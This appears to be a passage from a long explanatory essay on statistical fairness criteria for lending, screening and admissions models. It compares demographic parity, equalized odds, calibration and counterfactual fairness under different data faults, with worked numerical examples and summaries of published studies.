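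Kusner and colleagues defend the broader question by treating a change of race as shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. Silva adds that some aspects of race may have effects even though changing everything about race at once is difficult. This argument seems sound. He also repeats a jibe that several statisticians who deny that race can be a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race affects SAT scores, but this proves nothing about causation.

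Someone still has to specify what the bundle contains, and different choices can change whether a decision counts as fair. In the original example, the test was less accurate for group b because its members had shorter credit histories. The lender could ask what result an applicant would have had with a longer history, which is a clearer question than what result they would have had as a member of group a. It could check the answer by waiting for the history to lengthen, or by adding records of rent and utility payments to the file. This narrower question leaves out every other effect of group membership, so someone must decide which effects the lender should correct.

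The statistician Philip Dawid has raised a more general worry, separate from the philosopher's worry about race. He criticises counterfactual assumptions as metaphysical because no experiment could refute some of them. His criticism applies equally to a drug trial, where nobody sees the same patient both with and without the treatment. Silva shares Dawid's dislike of unnecessary counterfactuals but thinks fairness to individuals requires some counterfactuals. He recommends reporting the range of answers that the data allow. For a lender that accepts everyone who passes the uneven test, the share of people who would get a different decision if their group were different could be zero, as in the budget model, 20%, as in the glitch model, or even 100%, if group membership reversed every result.

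## Which account of the data makes the criteria agree

The counts from the uneven test fit several causal models, and the same lender can be fair under one and unfair under another. But sometimes a lender knows how its data went wrong, for instance because it has traced the mistakes to a careless debt collector. It can then tell which criterion suits the data, and in some cases counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a criterion that anyone can check from the file.

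### Two causal stories with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that call for different judgements but produce identical statistics. In both, the two groups are the same size, and 88% of group a and 12% of group b would repay. Let A be 1 for group a and −1 for group b.

In one situation, the lender sees a financial record that depends only on whether someone would repay. It averages 1 for people who would and −1 for people who would not, with the same spread in both groups. The most accurate score is the record plus A, where A is 1 for everyone in group a and −1 for everyone in group b. Adjusting scores by group looks like profiling. The record alone seems fairer, and it satisfies equalized odds.

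In the other, group membership is correlated with wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repaying. The most accurate score is wealth, which does not seem discriminatory. But this score violates equalized odds, and the best score that satisfies it is wealth minus A, which subtracts a point from everyone in group a and adds one for everyone in group b.

Someone in group b whose most accurate score is 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying. In the first story, her record is 1.5 and the lender has marked it down because of her group. In the second, the score is her wealth of 0.5, which the lender has not adjusted. A regulator with everyone's scores, groups and repayments could not tell which story was true. Seeing the inputs as well would help only if the regulator knew what they meant.

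Equalized odds therefore gives the same answer in both situations. It forbids profiling in the first. In the second, it requires an adjustment by group, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action. They defend the adjustment because it moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the lender.

Calibration gives the opposite answer in both. A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to repay in each group:

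P(Y = 1 | score = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, A = b), for every s

For a yes-or-no decision, this is the predictive parity mentioned earlier. Unlike the most accurate scores, the equalized-odds scores are not calibrated, because a score of zero means an 88% chance of repaying in group a and 12% in group b.

### Two beliefs about the data

Friedler and colleagues name two beliefs about such data. "What you see is what you get" means that the observed features closely match the true qualities. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities, even if their observed features differ. The second can also be a moral choice, and the mathematics is the same in that case. For example, a college may think that unequal schools have left the groups differently prepared and still decide not to hold this against applicants.

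Under the first belief, Friedler and colleagues recommend treating people with similar features similarly, a policy that matches none of the three criteria compared here. Under the second, they recommend treating the groups alike, as demographic parity does. Each policy does harm when its belief is false. Treating people with similar features similarly passes on any measurement bias against a group, and parity gives members of the better-performing group worse decisions than they deserve if the groups really differ.

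Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect the first belief to equalized odds. They apply both beliefs only to the target, so the first belief is that the recorded labels are correct, and the second is that the true base rates are equal. A rule "amplifies disparity" if its selection rates differ by more than the true base rates do. They consider a criterion suited to a belief if, when the belief is true, the criterion prevents amplification and still allows a perfect predictor.

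If base rates are equal, any gap in selection rates is amplification, so the rule must satisfy demographic parity, as a perfect predictor does. If the labels are correct, equalized odds is enough to prevent amplification, because the gap in selection rates is then (p − p′)(T − F), where p and p′ are the two groups' base rates and T and F are the shared true and false positive rates. This is never larger than the gap in base rates. If the labels are wrong, equalized odds can allow amplification. The hypothetical health program that predicted costs perfectly satisfied equalized odds on the cost data, yet it selected 50% of one group and 40% of another that was equally ill.

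Calibration does not prevent amplification under either belief. If 60% of group a and 40% of group b would repay, a lender could accept 99% of group a and 1% of group b and still have calibrated decisions, as long as 60.2% of those accepted and 39.8% of those rejected in each group would repay.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either belief is often exactly true. They suggest choosing α, the share of the recorded gap in base rates that one believes is real, and limiting the gap in selection rates to that share of the recorded gap. If the recorded base rates are 60% and 40% and half the gap is real, selection rates may differ by up to 10 percentage points. This is a sensible compromise, but the lender cannot learn α from the file, and limiting the gap does not control which people the lender picks.

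Both beliefs can be true at once. In the original example with the uneven test, the repayment records are correct and half of each group is qualified, so the beliefs support demographic parity and equalized odds equally. Yet accepting everyone who passes the test meets one criterion and violates the other. The fault is in the test, which is an input, and the beliefs are only about the target.

### Three ways to spoil a file

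Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, derive the fairness criterion from what went wrong with the data. To illustrate their result, suppose a lender's test is wrong for one person in five in each group, half of each group is qualified, and group membership affects neither the test nor repayment. Accepting everyone who passes is then counterfactually fair, and if the lender's data are complete and correct, it also meets demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration.

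Now suppose group b's file has one of three faults:

- **Label error.** The file lists 20% of the qualified people as unqualified. Anthis and Veitch give the example of crimes that are more likely to lead to prosecution when the offender belongs to one race.
- **Selection on the label.** The file omits half of the qualified people. A Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud may have had this kind of fault. It relied heavily on tips from citizens, and Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, think it plausible that people reported foreign offenders more often than Dutch ones.
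- **Selection on the inputs.** The file omits half of the people who passed the test. The bank that advertised mainly to the better-off members of group a would have a similar fault in its file.

The table shows how the lender's rule looks in each version of group b's file. Group a's file is always complete and correct.

| Group b's file | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accepted people listed as repaying | Rejected people listed as repaying | Criterion still met |
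|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (same as group a) | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | All three |
| Label error | 50% | 80% | 30% | 64% | 16% | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | 40% | 80% | 20% | 67% | 11% | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the inputs | 33% | 67% | 11% | 80% | 20% | Calibration |

The lender's rule is the same in every row, so an auditor who used the wrong criterion would accuse a fair lender of discrimination.

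### Following the paths

Anthis and Veitch prove the general pattern with causal graphs. Let W be the part of the inputs that group membership does not affect. They use the strict form of counterfactual fairness, in which the decision itself must be the same in both worlds, so a fair rule can depend only on W. Let S be whether a person is in the file. The relevant parts of the three graphs are:

- label error: W — Y → L ← A
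- selection on the label: W — Y → S ← A
- selection on the inputs: Y ← W → S ← A

A plain line means that either variable may affect the other.

Two variables are related if an open path connects them. A path is closed if it contains a collider, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head. Looking only at people with the same value of the collider opens the path there, while doing this with any other variable on the path closes it.

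In the label-error graph, each criterion corresponds to a different question about the paths.

1. Demographic parity asks whether W is related to A. The only path between them runs through L, where two arrows meet, so it is closed. Any rule based on W therefore has equal selection rates.
2. Equalized odds, when an auditor checks it on the file, compares people with the same L. This opens the path. Some of the people listed as unqualified in group b are really qualified, so the false positive rate there looks too high.
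3. Calibration asks whether L is related to A among people with the same score. The arrow from A to L connects them directly, and comparing people with the same score does not close it.

Under selection on the label, everyone in the dataset has the same value of S, which opens the path from W to A, so demographic parity fails. Comparing people with the same Y closes that path, so equalized odds holds. Under selection on the inputs, the open path from Y to A runs through W. Comparing people with the same W closes it, so calibration holds.

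Anthis and Veitch state the calibration result for yes-or-no decisions, but it can fail if the decision discards some of the information in W. Suppose a lender accepts people with high scores, of whom 90% repay, and people with medium scores, of whom 60% repay. If each group has 30 people at each of these score levels, 75% of those accepted in each group will repay. If group b's file omits half of its high scorers, the rate for group b falls to 70%, so the decision is no longer calibrated even though the score still is.

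Demographic parity corresponds to counterfactual fairness in only one of the three graphs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that the two criteria are equivalent, and criticizes counterfactual fairness for the weaknesses of demographic parity. That criticism does not apply in the other two graphs.

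An auditor still needs to know which graph is right. The file with label error would look the same if every record were correct and only 40 people in group b were qualified. An auditor who believed the records were correct might choose equalized odds and find the lender unfair. Álvarez therefore defines all three criteria, not only counterfactual fairness, relative to the causal model of whoever makes the prediction.

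### An experiment with income data

In 2023, Anthis and Veitch tested their results on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who has a high income. They assigned half the people to an invented group and changed the recorded race of 80% of its members to "Other". They then introduced each fault in turn, trained models on the faulty data and tested them on data without the fault.

Their counterfactually fair predictor starts with an ordinary model that uses both the inputs and the group. It computes each person's prediction once as a member of each group, then averages the two, weighted by group size. With the label-error file above, an ordinary model would give people who pass an 80% chance of repaying in group a and 64% in group b. The fair predictor gives both 72%.

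The table shows accuracy on the unbiased data and the fair predictor's gaps between the groups, in percentage points.

| Fault in the training data | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, fair predictor | Accuracy, model trained on unbiased data | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
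| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the inputs | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

The fair predictor met the matching criterion almost exactly each time and missed the other two. With label error, it was also more accurate than the ordinary model on unbiased data. On the faulty data, however, its accuracy was only 77.0%, against 82.8% for the ordinary model, so a lender that judged the two by its own records would have wrongly picked the ordinary model.

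Anthis and Veitch prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate on unbiased data under selection on the inputs, and under selection on the label if the overall base rate in the file is right. They do not prove this for label error, which averaging does not remove. In the lender's example, the fair predictor still estimates a 72% chance of repayment when the true chance is 80%, so a lender that required 75% would wrongly reject everyone. This fits the experiment, in which the fair predictor remained almost five points less accurate than a model trained on unbiased data.

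The test was easy because the invented group affected only one input. It also checked only one direction of the equivalence, showing that a counterfactually fair predictor meets the matching criterion. Anthis and Veitch want to use the other direction too, so that a lender could achieve counterfactual fairness by enforcing whichever criterion matches its data.

### What the equivalences assume

One assumption, that group membership has no real effect on the target, fails in the budget model from the last section. Accepting everyone who passes is counterfactually fair under that model, but it violates equalized odds because the true positive rates differ between groups, at 100% and 80%. It also violates calibration because the shares of accepted people who repay are 100% and 80%. Choosing either of these two criteria because people were missing from the file would not help.

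Anthis and Veitch also assume that, once we know W and the group, the other inputs contain no further information about the target. The glitch model violates this assumption because the test result depends on both creditworthiness and group membership. Their averaging method would assign a 90% chance of repaying to everyone who passes and a 10% chance to everyone who fails. A lender that used those figures would not be counterfactually fair, because only a lottery is counterfactually fair in this model.

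A third assumption, called faithfulness, is that no causal effects cancel exactly. In the glitch model, accepting everyone who passes meets demographic parity only because the two kinds of error in group b offset each other. Such cancellation may be rare in rules not designed to meet parity. But a lender that enforces parity to achieve counterfactual fairness adjusts its rule until the selection rates match, which can create such cancellation, so the assumption is least safe in this case.

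Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, provide some evidence on this. They used an AI image editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs, and human reviewers kept 374 of the 1,352 edited pairs. On a smile-detection dataset, a method for equalising error rates reduced the largest gap in those rates from 7.7 to 2.2 percentage points, but the share of predictions that changed with the person's apparent sex fell only from 18% to 16%. On a dataset for detecting blond hair, the same method reduced the gap from 47 to 19 points and the share of changed predictions from 10% to 5%. Jung and colleagues conclude that faithfulness fails on both datasets. The smile result supports this conclusion better, because the method left a large gap in error rates on the hair dataset.

 

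*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) takes a stricter test from Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, which rules out some cancellations. They divide the gap in selection rates into the direct effect of group membership, its indirect effects through other variables, and the part that comes from shared causes, and they require each to be zero. If group membership directly lowered a group's selection rate by 10 percentage points but raised it by 10 through schooling, demographic parity would hold but the stricter test would fail. The test requires a causal model, so it doesn't suit a lender that relies on parity to avoid building one.

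The equivalences also assume that group membership shares no causes with the inputs. Jung and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer to both versions of each photograph in the hair-colour task. The share of changed predictions fell from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the gap in error rates rose from 47 to 51 points. They attribute this to features such as hair length, which is correlated with sex in the photographs but was not changed by the editor. When they edited hair length instead, the predictions of the model trained this way changed for 20% of the photographs, compared with 15% for an ordinary model. A training method that made the model rely less on hair length reduced the gap to 13 points, but lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 93.1%. The share of changed predictions with this method was 4.4%.

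Rosenblatt and Witter's proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity still holds when there are no shared causes. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than men to graduate study in 1973. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. If sex influenced which department people chose, the university could violate both criteria even though every department treated men and women alike.

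Finally, each equivalence covers only one fault. Suppose group b's file lists 20% of the qualified people as unqualified and also omits half of those who passed. The fair lender then appears to select 33% of group b, with a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 18%. Of the people it accepted, 64% are listed as repaying. None of these figures matches group a's, so all three criteria fail. Real lenders often have both faults, because they see repayments only from people they accepted and record some of those wrongly.

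### Errors in the label and errors in the inputs

Anthis and Veitch match their first case, which they call "measurement error", with demographic parity. Liao and Naghizadeh found that parity generally fails when the data contain wrong scores, but they studied a different error. In Anthis and Veitch's graph, only the labels are wrong, and selection rates do not depend on the labels. Liao and Naghizadeh's lender uses wrong scores to set its thresholds.

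An input that is less accurate for one group depends on both the target and the group, so it is not part of W, and the equivalences do not apply. Before choosing demographic parity because the data are noisy, the lender therefore needs to know that the noise is in the label.

### Repairing the file instead

A lender that knows what went wrong may be able to correct the file. Favier and colleagues work out how each fault changes the recorded chance of repayment, assuming that the fault depends only on the true label and the group. Selection on the label multiplies the odds of repayment by the same number for every input in a group. In the example above, the odds in group b fall from 4:1 to 2:1 for people who pass, and from 1:4 to 1:8 for people who fail. Label error changes the probabilities linearly, in this example by multiplying them all by 0.8. The lender could reverse either change if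 it knew the multiplier, but it can't work that out from the file alone. It could do so if it also assumed that the groups have equal base rates.

Favier and colleagues also show that even if a criterion would hold in a fair world, enforcing it on biased data does not always recover that world. In the health-cost case, a hospital could equalise the number of patients it labels as ill in each group and still label the wrong patients.

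Generali Lince and colleagues adjust predictions to achieve parity among people of equal ability without using outcome labels. Wrong labels therefore cannot distort the adjustment, although they can still distort the predictions it starts from. The remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many people, and they prove that no method can do much better. However, more data will not correct a biased measure of ability.

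## Who gains and who loses when a criterion is enforced

A lender that knows which criterion suits the faults in its data must still decide whether to enforce it. Enforcement changes the decisions about particular people and leaves some of them worse off. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that these people often include members of the group the criterion was supposed to protect. They object to using the criteria as design rules, as in a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required programs that assess defendants before trial to have equal error rates across groups.

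### One bar, different error rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening as their main example. A blood test takes a patient some time and money, but early treatment is worth far more to anyone who has the disease. If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, a patient gains from the test when their risk of diabetes is above 1 in 50, or 2%. They use a threshold of 1.5%, which earlier researchers had proposed for patients of every race and which corresponds to a benefit of about 67 times the cost. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race, using a survey of about 15,000 US adults.

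| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 11% | 9% |
| Have a risk above 1.5% | 81% | 69% |
| Have a risk above 1.5%, among people without diabetes | 79% | 67% |

The second and third rows give the selection rates and false positive rates when doctors screen everyone whose risk is above 1.5%. This rule violates demographic parity and equalized odds, although it applies one standard to everyone and gives each patient the best decision for them. The rates differ because a larger share of Asian Americans, including healthy ones, are above the threshold.

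Error rates can differ between two groups even when a rule holds both to the same standard. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether the standard is the same depends on how the rule treats people at the margin, meaning those right at the threshold. An error rate also counts people far above or below the threshold, so it varies with how risk is distributed within each group.

Doctors could satisfy demographic parity by raising the risk threshold for screening to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans, so that 75% of each group is screened. An Asian American with a 2% risk would then miss a test worth 1.3 times its cost to her, and a White American with a 1.2% risk would take a test worth only 0.8 times its cost. Both would be worse off. Nobody would benefit, because tests are not scarce, so refusing one patient does not free a test for another.

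Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this conflict is the normal case. For almost every set of risk distributions, no rule that makes the best decision for each person satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but are as rare as a dart landing on one exact point, and a slight change in the data removes them.

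Hiding patients' race from the model does not solve the problem either. Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than White Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimates their risk. A threshold of 1.5% predicted risk then corresponds to an actual risk of 3% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans.

### Worse on every shared goal

College places are scarce, unlike diabetes tests, and people disagree about who should get them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that enforcing a fairness criterion usually leaves everyone in the dispute dissatisfied.

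Suppose every member of an admissions committee wants more graduates and more students from an under-represented target group, but they weigh these goals differently. Each member values admitting an applicant at

chance of graduating + λ if the applicant is in the target group

where λ is zero or more and differs between members. A rule is "strongly Pareto dominated" if some other rule that fills no more places is better for every value of λ. The rules that escape this set one bar for each group and admit everyone above it, because any other rule turns away a stronger applicant for a weaker one from the same group.

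With two groups, the committee has two thresholds to choose, one for each group. Because the number of places is fixed, choosing one threshold determines the other, and requiring equal true positive rates then determines both. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but the committee has no threshold left to adjust. The false positive rates might match by luck, but a small change in the data would make them differ again. So for almost every distribution of applicants, a rule that satisfies equalized odds is dominated. The paper proves similar results for counterfactual fairness, which in some settings permits only a lottery.

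In a 2022 simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues, 100,000 applicants compete for 50,000 college places. A third of them belong to the target group, whose members have had fewer educational opportunities on average. Opportunity affects preparation and test scores, and preparation determines the chance of graduating. The college sees only race and test scores. Counterfactual fairness requires a lottery, which would admit about 16,700 students from the target group. By the simulation's equations, about 31,000 of the 50,000 admitted students would graduate.

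The college could instead admit the top half of each group by test score. It would still take about 16,700 students from the target group, but roughly 38,000 of all the students admitted would graduate. It could then give a few more places to applicants from the target group and have both more target-group students and more graduates than under the lottery.

The researchers also tested three criteria based on what would happen to each applicant if the college admitted them:

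- Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates among people who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not.
- Principal fairness makes the same comparison, but also takes into account whether people would graduate if rejected, since they might do so elsewhere.
- Counterfactual predictive parity requires that rejected applicants in each group would have been equally likely to graduate.

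The study compared the best rule under each criterion with the best the college could do without one. In every case, another rule produced more graduates and admitted more students from the target group. A later version of the analysis, with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, gave the same result for every rule the criteria allowed, not only the best ones.

This argument mostly does not apply to demographic parity, which adds only one condition to the limit on places. Setting a separate cutoff for each group can satisfy both. Admitting the top half of each group meets demographic parity, and no other rule does better on both goals.

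Demographic parity can still harm the group it is meant to help. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reanalysed the health program that used costs as a stand-in for illness, using synthetic records that closely mirror those of about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients. They assumed the program had room for 2% of patients, about 1,000 people.

| Rule | Black patients enrolled | Enrolled patients who went on to have high costs |
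|---|---|---|
| Enrol those most likely to have high costs | 205 | 758 |
| Equal true positive rates | 113 | 747 |

Demographic parity gives the same result as equal true positive rates. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule selected them at a higher rate and identified a larger share of those who would need expensive care. Equalising either rate meant raising the threshold for Black patients, which took 92 places from a group whose needs the cost label already understated.

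Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs, and enforcing the same criteria increased the number of Black patients enrolled. One could therefore enforce a criterion only when it favours the disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that this still gives no reason to stop at exactly equal rates, since a hospital could enrol more or fewer Black patients. They would prefer that the hospital weigh those options openly.

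### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that the decision-maker's risk estimates are accurate. If they aren't, a rule that looks dominated in the recorded data may actually be the better one, as when equal opportunity corrected for unrecorded repayments in group b.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues recognise the danger and give their own example, in which the data used to train the diabetes model contain errors in the age and body mass index of Asian patients. The model then moves these patients' estimated risks towards the group's average, which is far above the screening threshold. As a result, 97% of them qualify for screening instead of 81%, even though the estimates are still calibrated.

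Comparing selection rates would at least give an auditor a reason to investigate, since the gap between the groups grows from 12 percentage points to 28. An auditor who checked only calibration would miss the problem. A bank could even exploit this weakness by judging everyone by ZIP code alone. If Black applicants lived mainly in ZIP codes with high default rates, the bank could refuse nearly all of them and remain calibrated, while ignoring evidence that many would repay.

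The paper recommends improving the data and choosing a better target. For the health program, it suggests predicting who would benefit most from extra care. By its rough estimates, that benefit was almost unrelated to how many chronic conditions a patient had (a correlation of 0.05). This is good advice for an institution that can get the data, but less useful to a regulator who suspects that a lender's records are wrong and cannot correct them.

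The theorem also doesn't quantify the loss from enforcing a criterion. In the health program, enforcing equal true positive rates lost only 11 of the 758 high-cost patients, but nearly half of the places for Black patients. Someone who cared mainly about the first figure could call the loss trivial. The proof covers only exact equality, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the spirit of their criticism applies to approximate versions.

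The better alternative may also be illegal. The rules that avoid domination generally set a different threshold for each group, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. If a college cannot legally use the alternative, it loses nothing when a fairness criterion rules it out. This is a weak defence of equalized odds, however, because it also tends to require different rules for each group.

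Finally, the committee's goals include only graduates and diversity. The theorem does not cover a member who thinks equally qualified applicants are owed equal chances, and who would therefore have a reason to settle for fewer graduates and less diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that people can favour fair procedures on principle, or because such procedures build trust, but complain that supporters of the formal criteria have rarely explained which principle they have in mind.

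### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that a perfectly fair predictor can violate almost all the statistical criteria. In his example, people receive coins with different biases, and the predictor is given each coin's true bias and predicts heads whenever the chance of heads is above 50%.

Suppose each person in two rooms of 100 flips a coin. In the first room, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. A predictor has each coin's chance of heads and predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. About 50 coins land heads in each room. The predictor correctly picks about 45 of them in the first room, a true positive rate of 90%, but only about 30 in the second, a rate of 60%. The false positive rates are 10% and 40%. It seems absurd to call the predictor unfair to the second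 room, since it used the best possible information about everyone and applied the same standard to them all.

Hedden's example shows that equalized odds is not a necessary condition for fairness. It is less clear that lenders resemble the predictor in his example. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a reply arguing that his conclusion does not carry over to most automated decisions today. According to the reply, the criteria are not necessary for every system but may be for some of the most widely used ones.

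The lender's case seems to differ from the coin case because a better test could tell which people in group b would repay, while nobody could predict the coins better. A qualified woman in group b whom the lender rejects can reasonably complain that it relied on a test that works badly for people like her. That is a reason to improve the test, but not to reverse accurate results in group a, which would not help her.

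Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes a position between these views. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and argues that a difference in this ratio is a good reason to suspect unfairness but does not itself amount to it. She adds that more accurate algorithms would reduce the problem, and thinks US law allows more use of race to improve accuracy than designers commonly assume. She also argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how we act.

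Hellman's measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives, can disagree with equalized odds in both directions. In Hedden's two rooms, the ratio is one to one (5 errors of each kind in the first room and 20 in the second), so it gives no reason to suspect unfairness, although the error rates differ greatly. The reverse happens with the test that errs for one in ten qualified people and one in ten unqualified people. Suppose 50 out of 100 people are qualified in group a and 20 out of 100 in group b. Accepting everyone who passes satisfies equalized odds, but group a has 5 false positives and 5 false negatives, while group b has 8 and 2, so the ratio is one in group a and four in group b.

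*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* goes further in defence of correcting unequal error rates. Some philosophers hold that calibration is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires. The paper replies that we do not think a hiring process is unfairly biased merely because it lacks calibration, and that there is no obvious reason to judge algorithms differently. It concludes that we should be open to adjusting a finished algorithm when false positive rates differ.

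Hellman's view seems the most useful for someone with imperfect data. A gap between groups may come from a bad test, bad records or a harmless difference in the spread of risk, and these causes need different responses. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, makes the related point that equalized odds can reveal a disparity but cannot explain it, however much data one has.

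### When people respond to the rule

The calculations so far treat the number of qualified people as fixed. In practice, people decide whether to train for a job or build up a credit record based on what they expect to gain.

Becoming qualified raises a person's chance of acceptance from their group's false positive rate, F, to its true positive rate, T. If acceptance is worth ω, becoming qualified is worth

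ω(T − F)

and a person will do it if it costs less than that. A rule can therefore weaken a group's incentive by rejecting too many qualified people or by accepting too many unqualified ones.

The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 how demographic parity can do the second. Suppose a job is worth $10,000, and the cost of training for it is spread evenly from zero to $12,500 in both groups. The employer's test never errs, and group b makes up a tenth of applicants. In group a, the employer hires everyone who has the skills and no one else, so training is worth the full $10,000 and 80% of the group trains.

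Suppose the employer believes that only 20% of group b has the skills. To hire 80% of each group, it takes the 20 skilled people out of every 100 in group b and 60 of the 80 unskilled people. An unskilled person in group b then has a 75% chance of the job, so training is worth only $2,500. Only 20% of the group trains, which confirms the employer's belief. The employer prefers hiring unskilled people from group b to turning away skilled people from the much larger group a. Without demographic parity, it would hire only skilled people from both groups, and 80% of group b would train.

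The trap depends on the employer's expectations. If the employer had expected 80% of group b to have the skills, parity would have changed nothing. Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, explain that the trap can arise when the minority is small and the test is accurate, because the employer then loses little by hiring unqualified people from the minority and loses a lot by rejecting qualified people from the majority.

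They prove that equalized odds rules out the trap. If T and F are the same in both groups, both have the same incentive to become qualified, and the same share of each does. Equal base rates make the selection rates equal, so in this model equalized odds eventually produces demographic parity. Equal opportunity doesn't guarantee this, because it allows F to differ between groups.

With the lender's uneven test, enforcing equalized odds leaves fewer people qualified. Suppose the lender accepts everyone who passes, and a loan is worth as much to applicants as the job above. T − F is 100% in group a and 60% in group b, so 80% of group a and 48% of group b become qualified. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender reverses one in five of group a's results, which lowers T − F to 60% there. Group a's qualified share falls to 48%, and group b gains nothing. A lottery would be worse still, because T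 − F would be zero and nobody would have a reason to become qualified.

Komiyama and Shimao estimated the effects with a US survey of 2,028 White and 782 Black young people. An imaginary firm wanted to hire applicants with an average school grade of at least 3.0, but could see only information such as their school records, attitudes and location. The researchers treated good grades as the result of effort and calculated how many people would make that effort under each rule. Welfare is in dollars per applicant, and total welfare includes the firm's.

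| Rule | Gap in the share qualified, in percentage points | Total welfare | Firm's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 9.8 | 2,339 | 1,614 |
| Same bar for both groups | 8.8 | 2,305 | 1,597 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8 | 2,411 | 1,565 |
| Equalized odds | 0 | 1,412 | 1,004 |

Equalized odds removed the gap but cut total welfare by 40%. White applicants' grades were easier to predict, so the firm had to make less accurate decisions about them to equalize error rates. Demographic parity widened the gap but raised total welfare by 3%, because a stricter standard for White applicants gave more of them a reason to work hard.

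These figures rest on strong assumptions. The model assumes that reaching the standard takes the same effort in both groups, which guarantees the zero in the last row. If it took twice as much effort in group b, for example because its schools were worse, equal incentives would produce only half as many qualified people there. Komiyama and Shimao also require the firm to meet the criterion with the signal it already has, whereas Hardt and colleagues hoped equalized odds would lead institutions to look for better information.

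### What a loan does to the borrower

A default harms the borrower as well as the lender. Lydia Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how lending changes a group's average credit score. In their example, repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only to people whose chance of repaying is at least 83%, so it turns away some people whose expected score a loan would raise.

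With the uneven test, a lender that sees group membership accepts nobody from group b unless a fairness criterion is enforced. Under either demographic parity or equal opportunity, it accepts the 50 people in group b who pass. Of those, 40 gain 75 points each and 10 lose 150 each, which raises the average score of the whole group by 15 points.

Accepting still more applicants can undo the benefit. Suppose the lender can predict repayment perfectly and 40 of the 100 people in group b would repay. Lending only to those 40 would raise the group's average score by 30 points. If a regulator made the lender accept 60 people from group b to match group a, the 20 defaults would cancel that gain, and any more defaults would push the average below where it started. Liu and colleagues show that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise a group's average score by more than unconstrained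 lending does, raise it by less, or make it fall.

Their result on faulty data is more favourable to the criteria. A lender that underestimates a group's scores lends too little to that group, so a criterion can increase lending further before the extra loans start to do harm. For example, suppose 80% of the people who pass in group b would repay, but the records list one repayment in five as a default. The recorded repayment rate is then only 64%. At that rate, a loan would lower a borrower's score by an average of 6 points, so a regulator might oppose more lending as harmful, even though each loan actually raises the score by an average of 30 points.

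### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to equalise errors in Smart Check, a model it built to decide which welfare applications to investigate for fraud or error. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the model in 2025.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The city reweighted the training cases until this gap had nearly disappeared, and in 2023 it tested the model on new applications.

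In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was not clearly better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project.

The training data may partly explain the reversal. They covered only people officials had already chosen to investigate, and the labels were the investigators' conclusions. Equal error rates on those data gave little assurance that the rates would be equal for a different set of people. The pilot cannot show which fault caused the reversal, but it revealed the problem before the city used the model on everyone.

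### Side effects under each data fault

The table shows what happens to the other two criteria when a lender enforces one. Unless a cell gives a different assumption, half of each group is qualified and the lender knows everyone's group. In the rows on labels and missing people, the test is equally accurate for both groups, and group membership affects neither the test result nor repayment.

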